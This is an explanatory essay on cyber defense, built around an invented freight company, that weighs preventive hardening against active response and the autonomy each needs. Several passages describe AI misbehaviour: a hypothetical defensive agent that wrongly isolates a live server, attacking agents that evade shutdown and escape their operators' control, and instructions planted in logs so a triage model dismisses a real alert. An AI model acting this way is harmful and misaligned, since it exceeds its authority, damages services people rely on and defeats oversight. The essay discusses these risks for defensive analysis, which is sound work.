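# Preventive hardening and active response in cyber defense, and how much autonomy each needs

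## Preventing attacks, responding to them, and what autonomy means

Cyber defense means keeping intruders out of computers and networks, and limiting what they can steal or break once inside. There are two broad approaches, and most organizations use some of both. Preventive hardening means changing a system before an attack so that whole kinds of attack fail, for example by writing software in a safer language or isolating the machine that holds the payroll. Active response means detecting an intrusion and acting against it while it is under way, for example by cutting an infected laptop off the network. Deciding how to divide effort between the two has become harder now that attackers and defenders both use AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the same AI capabilities serve attack and defense. For example, a system that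 finds flaws in code helps both intruders trying to break in and software makers trying to repair the flaws first.

Norwell Freight, an invented company that arranges shipping and employs 300 people, serves as an example here. Its customers upload customs papers to a file server that anyone on the internet can reach. Staff laptops, an accounting database and the backups are on the same network as that server. Norwell has two IT administrators, and neither works nights.

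The file server is part of Norwell's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. The US standards agency NIST also includes points where an attacker can try to take data out. Norwell's other points include its email inboxes and the remote login that staff use from home.

### The life of a flaw

Norwell bought its file-server software from another company. Years ago, a programmer at that company wrote a routine that copies the name of each uploaded file into a block of memory without checking that the name fits. A name that is too long spills into the neighboring memory, and an attacker who carefully crafts the excess text can make the server run the attacker's own commands. Such a weakness is a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it is an exploit.

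*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes five events in a flaw's life: a programmer introduces it, someone finds it, the public learns of it, the software's maker releases a fix (a patch), and the last affected machine receives the patch. The order can change. If a researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker can announce the flaw and the patch together. If an attacker finds it first, the flaw is a zero-day, which attackers can use before the maker has a fix.

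Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and estimated that an average of about four years passes between the code change that introduces a flaw and the one that fixes it. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code base of the Chrome browser, and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw's chance of being removed in the next month does not depend on its age. Under that distribution, with a four-year average, half of all flaws would last more than 2.8 years and about 8% more than ten. The sample includes only flaws that were eventually found and fixed, and it predates AI tools that search code on a large scale.

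The last part, between the release of the patch and its installation, depends on Norwell. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) traced three flaws through security incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center. One was in phf, a directory-lookup program that came with common web servers. The details became public in February 1996, and instructions for correcting the flaw followed within weeks. An attack script appeared in June, and reported intrusions climbed in August and continued until November 1998. The three flaws had more reported incidents than any others in the CERT records, so they are not typical, but they do show that a patch protects only the machines that have it.

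Arbaugh and colleagues describe a machine as hardened when it has every security patch, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised once an attacker has succeeded. By that standard, Norwell's server is hardened the day before anyone discovers the file-name flaw. Preventive hardening also aims to protect against undiscovered flaws. A memory-safe language such as Rust would have prevented the overflow by ruling out reads and writes outside permitted memory. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets a written specification of exactly what it must and must not do. Both measures are up to the software's maker. Norwell can install patches promptly, which removes one flaw at a time, and shrink its attack surface by accepting uploads only from addresses it knows.

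### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an attacker reaches the server before it is patched. MITRE, a US research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog that sorts attacker behavior under 15 goals, beginning with reconnaissance and ending with "impact", the manipulation or destruction of systems and data. An intruder need not pursue all of them, and four stages are enough to describe the attack at Norwell.

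In the first stage, entry, the attacker uploads a file with an overlong name and takes control of the file-server program. That program runs under an account with few rights, so the second stage is gaining more privileges. The US cybersecurity agency CISA explains that intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access, but need higher permissions to carry out their aims. They commonly get these permissions through misconfigurations and further vulnerabilities. At Norwell, a badly configured backup task gives the intruder full control of the machine.

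The third stage is lateral movement, in which the intruder spreads from the first compromised machine to others. The intruder finds an administrator's saved password and uses it to log in to the accounting database. This login looks like an administrator's normal work. MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials with the network's own tools may be stealthier for intruders than bringing in their own software. In the fourth stage, the intruder copies the customer records out, encrypts the database and the backups, and demands a ransom.

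Hardening still helps after an attacker gets in, because it can reduce the blast radius, which is everything the attacker can reach after taking over one component. At Norwell, the blast radius was the whole company, and two measures would have reduced it. Under least privilege, each user, program or component has only the access its task needs, so the backup task would have had no administrator's rights to give away. Compartmentalization divides a system into parts so that control of one does not give control of the rest. If Norwell had put the file server on its own network, with no route to the database, the stolen password would have been far less useful.

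Active response deals with the same stages once an attack is under way. The file server never contacts the accounting database in normal business, so a monitoring program can raise an alert the first time it does. An administrator can then disconnect the server, close the intruder's sessions and change the stolen password. A large part of the appeal of these steps is that they don't require knowing how the attacker got in, whether through an overflow, a zero-day or a guessed password. But they do require a person or program to notice the intruder. If the dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before detection, is long enough for the records to be copied, no later response can undo the theft.

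Response can also do damage by mistake. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a defensive agent sees many files being renamed at once on an important server, a common sign of ransomware. The agent isolates the server, ends user sessions and freezes an account. But the activity was a planned data migration, and the agent has taken down a service that customers were using. The same thing could happen at Norwell if it moved its customs papers to a new disk one weekend.

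### Four features of autonomy

Vendors and researchers use the word "autonomous" for very different systems. Four features matter for a defensive system: which actions it may take, how long it runs, how freely it chooses its own subgoals, and whether a person must approve what it does. A tool that may disconnect machines has a wider range of actions than one that may only read Norwell's logs. Running time can vary from a ten-minute scan to continuous monitoring. Norwell gives a system more freedom to choose subgoals by telling it to "find out how the intruder got in and stop it" than by telling it to "disconnect this server", because the system must work out the steps itself.

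A system can run without supervision and still be limited in what it can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "autonomy" only for the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user's involvement. They treat the range of available tools as part of a separate property, agency. Their example is a program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator, which gives it high autonomy and low agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, make a similar point about factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

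Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it may sound. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) observes, requiring approval is a design choice, but whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself. For example, an administrator's approval to delete a backup does not make the backup recoverable.

### A ladder of defenses

These features distinguish an AI service from an autonomous agent. An AI service is an AI system given a bounded task, with set inputs, resources and an end point. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over time and chooses its own steps without needing approval for each one. A playbook falls between the two. It is a response authorized in advance that runs when a stated condition is met. The table below places all three among the defenses Norwell might use, with two kinds of agent at the bottom.

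| Defense | Example at Norwell | Permitted actions | Duration | Choice of subgoals | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed control | A firewall rule blocks traffic from the file server to the database | One | Until someone changes it | None | Once, at installation |
| AI service run on demand | A model checks the server's settings and drafts corrections | Read set files, write a report | Ends with the report | Only within the task | A person starts it and decides what to do with the result |
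| Playbook | If files change faster than a set rate, disconnect the server | The listed steps | Always ready, brief when it runs | None | In advance, for the stated condition |
| Adaptive agent with limits | An agent investigates alerts and may isolate laptops | Those on an approved list | Continuous | Wide, inside the limits | In advance for listed actions, case by case for the rest |
| Open-ended agent | An agent with administrator's rights has the goal "keep Norwell secure" | Whatever its access allows | Indefinite | Full | None for individual steps |

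A higher rung does not mean more autonomy in every respect. A playbook acts while both administrators sleep, but it makes no choices. The AI service one rung below may explore thousands of settings in an order it chooses, though it doesn't change any of them by itself. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for teaching the use of AI in security, makes the same distinction between automation, which executes predefined tasks, and autonomy, which adapts to situations that nobody programmed. The need to react at machine speed is therefore a reason to automate, but not by itself a reason to install an agent.

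The fourth rung depends on how well someone can write down the limits. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes systems that need approval for each action from systems that work inside an "action envelope", a class of actions that an accountable person authorizes beforehand. Every action in the envelope, such as blocking an internet address for an hour, must be reversible on a timescale the organization can tolerate. Ghanem holds that most disputes about human oversight are about which of these two arrangements people mean.

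Kang and colleagues define the envelope more exactly, treating an agent's authorized scope as a subset of *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*, where *A* is the set of asset types, *T* the time windows, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. Each permitted action combines all four. Norwell might let its agent isolate a staff laptop on an ordinary day but forbid it to touch the accounting database. It might also suspend automatic isolation during a data migration, which would have prevented the mistaken shutdown. Some conditions can temporarily widen the scope. For example, strong evidence of ransomware can permit the agent to isolate a machine that is normally off limits.

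They also measure oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. An organization can estimate this from its records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts. At Norwell at three in the morning, the probability is close to zero, so a rule requiring a person to approve every action would prevent the agent from acting until the office opens.

Defensive systems mostly have low autonomy. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive AI systems on an autonomy scale from 0 to 3. The offensive systems clustered at level 3 and largely ran without human approval. Most of the defensive ones were spread over levels 0 to 2, where a person still approves the critical steps, and only a small minority reached level 3. Part of the gap is probably because defensive systems work on machines that people need, while many offensive systems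 run in sealed test environments where mistakes harm nobody. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) predicts that most agentic applications, in security or elsewhere, will remain at levels where people invoke or supervise them.

### The dispute

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that bounded AI services can together do whatever general agents could do, which would leave little practical reason to build such agents. Security is a leading candidate for an exception. Unlike a document being translated, an intruder adapts, looking for another route when one is closed, so a defense made of tasks with fixed end points may always lag behind the intruder. This objection can run together three claims that each need separate evidence: that defenders need active response, that the response must be automated, and that it requires an agent with open-ended discretion. Norwell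 could accept only the first and rely on its two administrators, or accept the first two and install playbooks or an agent with a short list of permitted actions.

Four views of cyber defense bear on how much autonomy it needs. The first holds that prevention, using bounded AI services, can provide most of the defense. The second holds that nothing can replace active response inside the defender's own network. The third, persistent engagement, holds that a state should continuously contest its adversaries' cyber operations. It includes defending forward, which means acting against threats near their source, outside one's own networks. The fourth relies on deterrence, either by denial, which discourages attacks by making success unlikely or resource-intensive, or by punishment, which threatens attackers with later penalties. Punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried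 out or ordered an attack.

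## The view that prevention can do most of the work

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* makes the fullest case for prevention, as part of its argument that bounded AI services can replace general agents. It is about AI systems far more capable than people, and its discussion of security is mostly about physical attacks, so applying it to a company like Norwell takes some care.

### Services instead of agents

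Drexler observes that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. No single service needs every ability, and developers can meet new demands by building new services, with AI doing more and more of that work. A general agent would need the same abilities but would combine them in one opaque system that is apt to pursue goals in the wider world. Drexler thinks that even military and economic competition do not in themselves require such a system.

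Separate services are also easier to check, because independent systems can propose, attack and review the same design. At Norwell, one service could draft firewall settings and another, from a different vendor, could look for ways through them, without either needing standing control of the network.

One objection is that competition rewards speed, and people are slow. Drexler partly accepts this. In missile defense and high-frequency trading, he expects AI systems to control actions directly, because a side that waits for a person may lose. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, where they have more time and mistakes are more serious. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so the people in charge lose little by choosing for themselves. A strategy made slowly can still include very fast actions. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy,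 which planners revised over decades and which provides for immediate counterstrikes. Similarly, Norwell's administrators can take their time approving a playbook that runs immediately when needed.

This leaves attacks that nobody foresaw. Drexler thinks that surprises requiring a large change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, especially if leaders have had excellent advice. But he gives no evidence of how rare they would be, and attackers have a reason to create them. He adds that people could approve strategies that allow "great flexibility" in extraordinary circumstances, but that much flexibility could bring back the open-ended discretion that the services model was supposed to make unnecessary.

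### A well-prepared world

Drexler then argues that hostile superintelligent agents would not necessarily be able to take over a world that had prepared for them. The research that would make such agents possible can produce very capable AI services first. Defenders can use these services to build strong defenses before any such agent exists to resist them, which Drexler calls "unopposed preparation". An agent that appeared later would have no monopoly on superintelligence and would face defenders with far more resources.

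The defenses would come from a design contest in which a red team devises attacks and a blue team devises defenses, with AI services doing the work on both sides. The organizers would give the attackers better capabilities in the simulations, for example techniques that nobody has demonstrated, but give the defenders far more resources. The aim is to find the conditions under which a defense blocks every attack with a wide margin of safety. Defenders would then deploy the resulting systems before the threat arrives, with more equipment and computing power than they should need.

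The contest is a bounded task, but the defense continues after it. The last two of Drexler's four steps are ongoing surveillance, which would collect enough information to put an upper limit on what untrusted actors could physically do, and ongoing security measures, which would forestall threats. His plan therefore still includes response, but he claims it can be bounded because the contest lets designers work out beforehand what to watch for and how to react. On the ladder of defenses, that corresponds to a playbook or to an agent with a list of permitted actions.

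Drexler mentions hacking only briefly in this argument, remarking that practical operating systems can already provide "mathematically provable, hence unhackable, security guarantees", and points to seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof. "Unhackable" applies only to the guarantees that the proof covers. Norwell's intruder logged in to the accounting database with an administrator's real password, and an operating system proven to enforce its access rules correctly could still have allowed that.

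### Proofs, scale and permanent fixes

Drexler's later *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* (2024) describes AI systems that write each program together with a proof that it meets its specification. A small, simple program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. A bad choice by the AI wastes computing time but cannot get faulty code past the checker, so nobody has to trust the AI. Developers could use this method to replace existing software from the bottom up, starting with the basic operations of the processor. Drexler notes that the specification must be right and the hardware must work as intended, and that chip manufacturing leaves attackers some openings.

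The same method can limit an AI system that monitors for threats. Drexler imagines one that searches sensitive personal records freely for signs of danger, but can act only by passing specific evidence to a reporting program that has been proved to follow privacy rules. So even detection does not have to involve broad powers to act.

Drexler's synthesis of January 2026, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, predicts that AI models will increasingly generate code with proofs, and that AI will make it possible to deploy defensive systems quickly "at scales that make offense pointless". As he explains in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), people who ask whether a technology favors defense usually assume that both sides deploy similar amounts of it. A defender that deployed vastly more, as in the second prediction, could win even if stopping each attack took more effort than launching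 it.

The security writer Bruce Schneier extends the case for prevention to ordinary software that has not been proved correct. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), he argues that AI tools for finding flaws are worth more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders can "patch the code and deny it to attackers forever". An attacker's discovery loses its value once someone repairs the flaw, so defensive work accumulates in a way that offensive work does not. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, goes further. According to SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*, she blames most breaches on flawed software rather than advanced attackers. She believes AI could repair enough of it to bring about "the end of cybersecurity", provided that the AI tools are themselves secure and well governed.

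These arguments share three premises: defenders can change the code they depend on, the code has a finite number of flaws or whole classes of them can be ruled out, and defenders prepare before the attack.

### Who can change the code

The first premise fits Mozilla, which owns the code of its Firefox browser and can release a new version at any time. But even Mozilla cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of code in C++, an older language without Rust's protections, as it explains in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

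Norwell is in a weaker position because another company owns its file-server software. Schneier points out that vendors control when patches appear, and that large organizations delay installing them because an update can break other systems. Norwell gets the permanent protection Schneier describes only once it installs the patch. Many internet-connected devices have no security team behind them, and some cannot accept patches.

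A published patch can increase the risk to systems that have not installed it. Chauvin notes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) that attackers can work backward from the patch to the flaw it repairs, which may have been obscure before. For this reason, he predicts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, though he expects AI to favor defense in the long run.

Schneier suggests that AI systems could test each patch on a replica of the customer's network, and that new license terms could let customers repair software they bought. For old software that nobody can reliably patch, he proposes AI-powered intrusion detection that keeps adapting and blocks malicious input before it reaches the flaw. So even his deliberately optimistic essay includes continuous defense.

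### Whether flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a simple model to show why it matters that flaws are finite. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender, searching independently, finds and fixes *D*. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one the defender missed. The expected number of zero-days left to the attacker is therefore:

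*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Better search tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders have found most of the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. They also count a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. If both sides found all 100 flaws and Norwell had installed only 90 of the patches, there would be no zero-days left, but an attacker could still exploit the ten unpatched flaws. Their assumption that the two sides search independently leads them to underestimate the defender's chances, because two sides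 with similar tools will tend to find the same flaws.

Mozilla believes the end of this process is in sight. It declared that "the defects are finite" after an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An elite human researcher could have found all of them, and Mozilla attributes this to Firefox's modular design, which is meant for people to understand. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding and introduce more complex flaws as fast as AI finds them.

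Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if an attacker and a defender each independently found 75 of 100 flaws, the attacker would still have, on average, about 19 zero-days that the defender had missed. If both used the same AI model and found the same flaws, the attacker would have none. The overlap between the two searches may therefore matter as much as their thoroughness.

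Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* for using AI to prove critical components correct before release instead of endlessly patching them. After patching, defenders still don't know how many flaws remain. They would not need to know if they could exclude whole classes of flaws. Galois works in formal verification and has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument does address that weakness of patching.

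Attacks would continue even if flaws ran out. Schneier expects attackers to move "up the stack" to stolen passwords, deceived users and features whose misuse designers did not foresee. They could also try to manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on. An essay in Lawfare describes a precedent, in which 8,500 Microsoft employees stopped developing Windows features while the company retrained its staff to design secure software. It cites the resulting drop in vulnerability as one reason deception later became more important to attackers. Hardening worked in that case, but defenders then had to watch more for deception.

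### Whether preparation is unopposed

In Drexler's argument, preparation can go ahead undisturbed because the opponent is a superintelligent agent that nobody has built yet. Norwell's opponents, however, are people who are already attacking. When Drexler wrote in 2024 that preparation "need not trigger opposition", he was discussing contingency planning by governments, not repairs to a network under attack. He had also warned in 2019 that AI services could empower people who intend harm, though he expected the same services to help with detection and defense.

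Attackers already have capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, mainly by speeding up existing methods, although its effect on the number of attacks is unknown. Galois reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into water infrastructure serving more than five million people around Monterrey, Mexico. Defenders can also be slower to adopt AI because, according to the safety report, critical sectors need reliable tools and lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, a constraint attackers don't face. In May 2026, a month after his optimistic essay, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* of a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models were finding and exploiting in systems designed for a human pace.

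In a small experiment, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in hacking contests where teams attack and defend at the same time, so the defenders had no head start. The defending agents succeeded in patching 54.3% of the time, while the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared once the analysis included operational constraints. A contest is much simpler than a company's network, but the result is a reason not to assume that good patching tools are enough when both sides start together.

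The best reply is that defenders can give themselves a head start. A software maker can search new code for flaws before releasing it, when attackers have no copy to study. Preparation is then unopposed, at least if the maker's own systems are secure. Developers of AI models can also give defenders access first. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a handful of organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage network attacks autonomously, so the restriction kept a serious offensive tool from the public while Mozilla repaired Firefox.

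This kind of head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. Its value depends on how many repairs reach users before then. Norwell was not one of the selected organizations, so it benefits only through the patches it installs. For software already in use, defenders are therefore trying to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. They can start early, but they also have to detect and contain intruders who get in before the fixes are in place.

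## The view that active response cannot be replaced

However well a company hardens its systems, it will probably leave something open, and then it has to deal with whoever gets in. Supporters of active response give four reasons: an attacker needs only one path, a stolen password makes an intruder look like an employee, systems change after someone hardens them, and attackers adapt.

### One open path

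Suppose Norwell has 100 points where an attacker could enter, and each has a 99% chance of being secure. If the points are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Inside the network the odds can reverse, because an intruder may have to get past several defenses, while the defender needs to notice only once. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models both prevention and detection. In a "blockade", the defender relies on at least one of *n* layers to stop each attack. If each layer fails with probability *p* and attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through every layer is:

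*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*

If each layer of defense fails 43% of the time, ten layers would have a 99.9% chance of stopping all of five attempts, and 27 layers would do as well against five million. This is encouraging for prevention, but the calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures.

Lohn then considers attackers who keep trying each layer until it breaks, after which it stays broken. Every layer eventually fails, so its value lies in delaying the attacker until the defender notices. Breaking a layer takes an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts. If each attempt has a probability *u* of going unnoticed, Lohn puts the chance of passing all the layers undetected at:

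*u* raised to the power *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If nobody is watching, *u* is 1 and every persistent attacker gets in. Lohn's example has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, and 100,000 attackers. The formula gives a chance of less than 5% that any attacker gets in. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

These results are too favorable to the defender, because the formula uses the average number of attempts for every attacker. Some attackers will break several layers quickly and leave little to detect. If the number of attempts varies as the model's assumptions imply, the chance of a breach with the example's 15 layers is about 99%, and getting it below 5% takes 22 layers. Detection still matters a great deal, because doubling the detection rate with 15 layers reduces the chance of a breach to about 1%.

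### An intruder with a real password

The intruder logged in to Norwell's accounting database with a real password. The login was suspicious only because it came from the file server and the intruder then copied a large volume of customer records. In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with AI agents. An agent that stays within its legitimate permissions can gain privileges, disable defenses and copy data out in ways that look routine until investigators reconstruct the whole sequence.

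This makes monitoring both necessary and hard. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI attackers to keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms and to blend in with the agents that companies use for IT administration. A honeypot, a decoy with no legitimate users, avoids part of this difficulty. If Norwell set up a fake payroll database, any login to it would be suspicious, even one with a valid password.

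### Changing systems and adaptive opponents

A hardened system may not stay hardened. One of Norwell's administrators could open a route from the file server to the database for a weekend migration and forget to close it. A newly discovered flaw can also expose a system that nobody has changed. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, warn that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known.

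Their remedy, which they present as speculation, is mostly continuous prevention, in which AI keeps finding and repairing flaws before release and in software already running. Change is therefore as much a reason for frequent checks as for active response, although an attacker can still strike between a change and the next check.

Adaptive opponents will look for such gaps. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) represents a network as a graph whose edges are the moves open to an attacker, such as going from a web server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges, and spending more on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it. The attacker sees this allocation before choosing a route. The attacker's return is the payoff divided by the cost.

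In one example, the database is worth more than the web server in front of it. If the defender spends its whole budget on the database, the attacker can take the web server at no cost. If the defender spends it all on the web server, the attacker gets a return of 5. Splitting the budget evenly limits that return to 1.

Finding the best fixed split requires knowing every edge and what the attacker wants. Barth and colleagues show that a defender without this knowledge can follow a fixed rule that shifts budget after each attack toward the edges the attacker used. They prove that over many rounds the attacker's average profit converges to what it would be against the best fixed defense. But the defender must be able to see past attacks and move the budget freely, and no single attack can be catastrophic. At Norwell, losing the database and its backups at once could violate the last condition.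 The defender in this model also changes the defenses between attacks, so the theorem supports learning from intrusions more directly than interrupting them.

### Assume breach

Many security engineers follow a design principle called "assume breach", which means building and running a system as if an intruder were already inside. According to Microsoft, this limits the trust the system places in applications, user identities and networks, including the organization's own. Norwell's database, for example, would not trust a login just because it came from the company network.

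The strategy probably has no single origin. Microsoft dates its own use of it to 2009. It reached a wider public in December 2010, when Fox News reported remarks by Debora Plunkett, then head of the National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate. She said that the agency had to build systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in, and that there was no "static state of security". Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought this was hardly new, since anyone doing layered security properly already assumed some breaches.

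At Microsoft, a full-time "red team" attacks the company's live cloud infrastructure without warning its engineers, and a "blue team" has to detect each attack and respond as if it were real. Afterward the two teams share what they found, including configuration errors and other weaknesses to repair.

The "assume breach" principle therefore supports least privilege and compartmentalization as well as response. But it is a planning assumption, and Norwell can't work out from it how likely a breach is or how much of its budget should go to response.

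### Highly autonomous attackers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is concerned about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. At a minimum, such an agent could carry out an operation comparable to one by ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. It would also have to obtain computing power, coordinate copies of itself and avoid shutdown, so its operators might lose control of it.

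There is some evidence that AI agents are doing more of the work in cyberattacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign in September 2025 against about 30 organizations in which AI agents did 80–90% of the work, though people still directed it. They also describe a honeypot built by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, to catch AI attackers. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts, among which Palisade identified 14 potential AI agents and confirmed three. Most of the traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets, so the small number of agents found is weak evidence about how often skilled attackers use them.

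The institute proposes four layers of defense:

- **Delay:** slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, for example by restricting access to models.
- **Defend:** harden likely targets and reduce their attack surface.
- **Detect:** identify malicious AI activity.
- **Disrupt:** impose costs on attackers or stop their operations, for example by cutting off their computing power or accounts.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues would give detection priority because other measures depend on it. Defenders can't shut down an attacker's infrastructure until they have found it, and they need to understand a new kind of attack before they can adapt to it. A hardened server may stop an attempt without revealing that the same attacker is trying hundreds of other companies.

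They also expect AI to weaken an advantage defenders have had against conventional worms. A worm repeats the same attack everywhere, so one patch or shared signature can stop it. An AI attacker can vary its code and methods for each target. It can also divide the work among several AI providers, none of which sees enough to recognize the attack. Hardening that removes a whole class of flaws would still work against every variation that depends on them.

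### Competition and military use

Critics of Drexler's 2019 report questioned whether bounded services would survive competition. One sympathetic reviewer estimated that having people check each part of an AI-run search for a cancer cure might delay it by hours to months. The reviewer expected most people to accept that delay, and could not think of a realistic case where it would create a strong incentive to use a general agent.

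Another critic cited stock trading, where AI systems already trade for profit faster than people can supervise. US regulators found that high-speed trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged, though others credit it with helping prices recover quickly. Drexler already accepts direct AI control of such trading, and a trading system can work at that speed even if it can do little more than buy and sell.

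The critic worried more about military AI. Military goals are harder to specify than profit, but developers could probably find workable substitutes, and rivalry would push them to use unsafe systems. Another objection was that a country might gain a secret lead in computing hardware and use its AI services aggressively while others had nothing comparable for defense. That would undermine Drexler's hope that defenders could prepare in advance with more resources. These are reasons to expect some states to build or misuse powerful systems, but they leave open whether the defenders would then need open-ended agents.

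Military researchers have argued for defensive agents. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (Kott and Gluschke, 2018) describes a NATO research group's design for software that would hide in military networks, detect enemy malware, and destroy or degrade it. The report argues that the agents must learn on their own because the malware keeps evolving. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) considers an autonomous vehicle with limited communications. A distant security center often couldn't protect the vehicle, and nearby soldiers would lack the time or skill, so its defensive agent would have to act alone.

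*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) extends the argument to a society full of automated systems, and says autonomous defenders must replace human-based defense there. The vehicle is a more convincing case because no person is available to help, so its agent would need to act without approval. But the agent might not need unlimited authority. Designers could let it restart components or restore software while forbidding it to interfere with the brakes.

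### Three conclusions

The arguments for response support three different conclusions, and few of them reach the third.

| Argument | Is response needed? | Must it be automated? | Does it need an open-ended agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers need one path | Yes | Only if people would be too slow | No |
| Valid passwords hide intruders | Yes | Monitoring, yes; action, only if people would be too slow | No |
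| Systems change | Partly, since frequent checks also help | Checks, mostly | No |
| Opponents adapt | Yes | Not for this reason alone | Only if fixed limits would prevent an adequate response |
| Rivals act at machine speed | Yes, if they are attacking | Yes | No |
| Isolated devices have no human help | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if designers cannot foresee what actions it will need |

Supporters of bounded services can accept everything in the second column and much of the third. Microsoft divides its blue team's work into steps such as gathering evidence, recognizing a compromise, sorting alerts, establishing how far the intruder got, and containing or evicting them. Many of these steps could be separate AI services. A detection service, for example, could compare the past hour's logins with normal patterns and then stop. Running it every hour would give Norwell continuous coverage without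 a continuously running agent.

Sorting alerts, or triage, also has a clear start and end. A service receives an alert and the related logs, and returns a judgment with its evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security centers received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unreviewed. In a simulated exercise they describe, an AI assistant halved the number of alerts that people had to review. Analysts checked all its output at first, and let it handle routine decisions on its own only after it had proved reliable.

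For containment, Norwell could use a playbook that disconnects the file server when it contacts the database. Limiting what each component can do doesn't make it reliable. An intruder could hide instructions to the triage model in text that ends up in the logs, and the model might then dismiss a real alert. A triage service without permission to change anything couldn't do damage directly, but its mistake could leave the intruder free to continue.

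Investigation is harder to divide up because each discovery determines where to look next. It suits an adaptive agent with limits, which could read Norwell's logs freely but isolate only staff laptops. For many organizations, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy favors limited defensive tools over broadly capable agents. A broadly capable agent is useful because it has access to the network and knows it well, but this would also make the agent dangerous if an attacker took it over.

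Attackers can learn playbooks and evade them. Ransomware could encrypt files just slowly enough to stay below Norwell's alarm threshold. If the company survived the attack, administrators could then change the threshold, much as the learning defender in Barth and colleagues' model shifts its budget. The case for an open-ended agent is therefore strongest when an attack is new, too fast for people to handle, and ruinous the first time. Once Norwell noticed such an attack, it could still disconnect its whole network and lose a day's business. A hospital that depends on its network to monitor patients may not have that option.

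## The view that defense requires continuous operations in foreign networks

All the responses described so far take place inside the defender's own network. If Norwell's administrators throw an intruder out, the criminals keep their servers, tools and list of targets, and can attack another freight company the next day. The doctrine of persistent engagement extends defense into the networks that attackers use. It is meant for states, so Norwell could benefit from it only indirectly. US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, has followed it since 2018.

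### Constant contact

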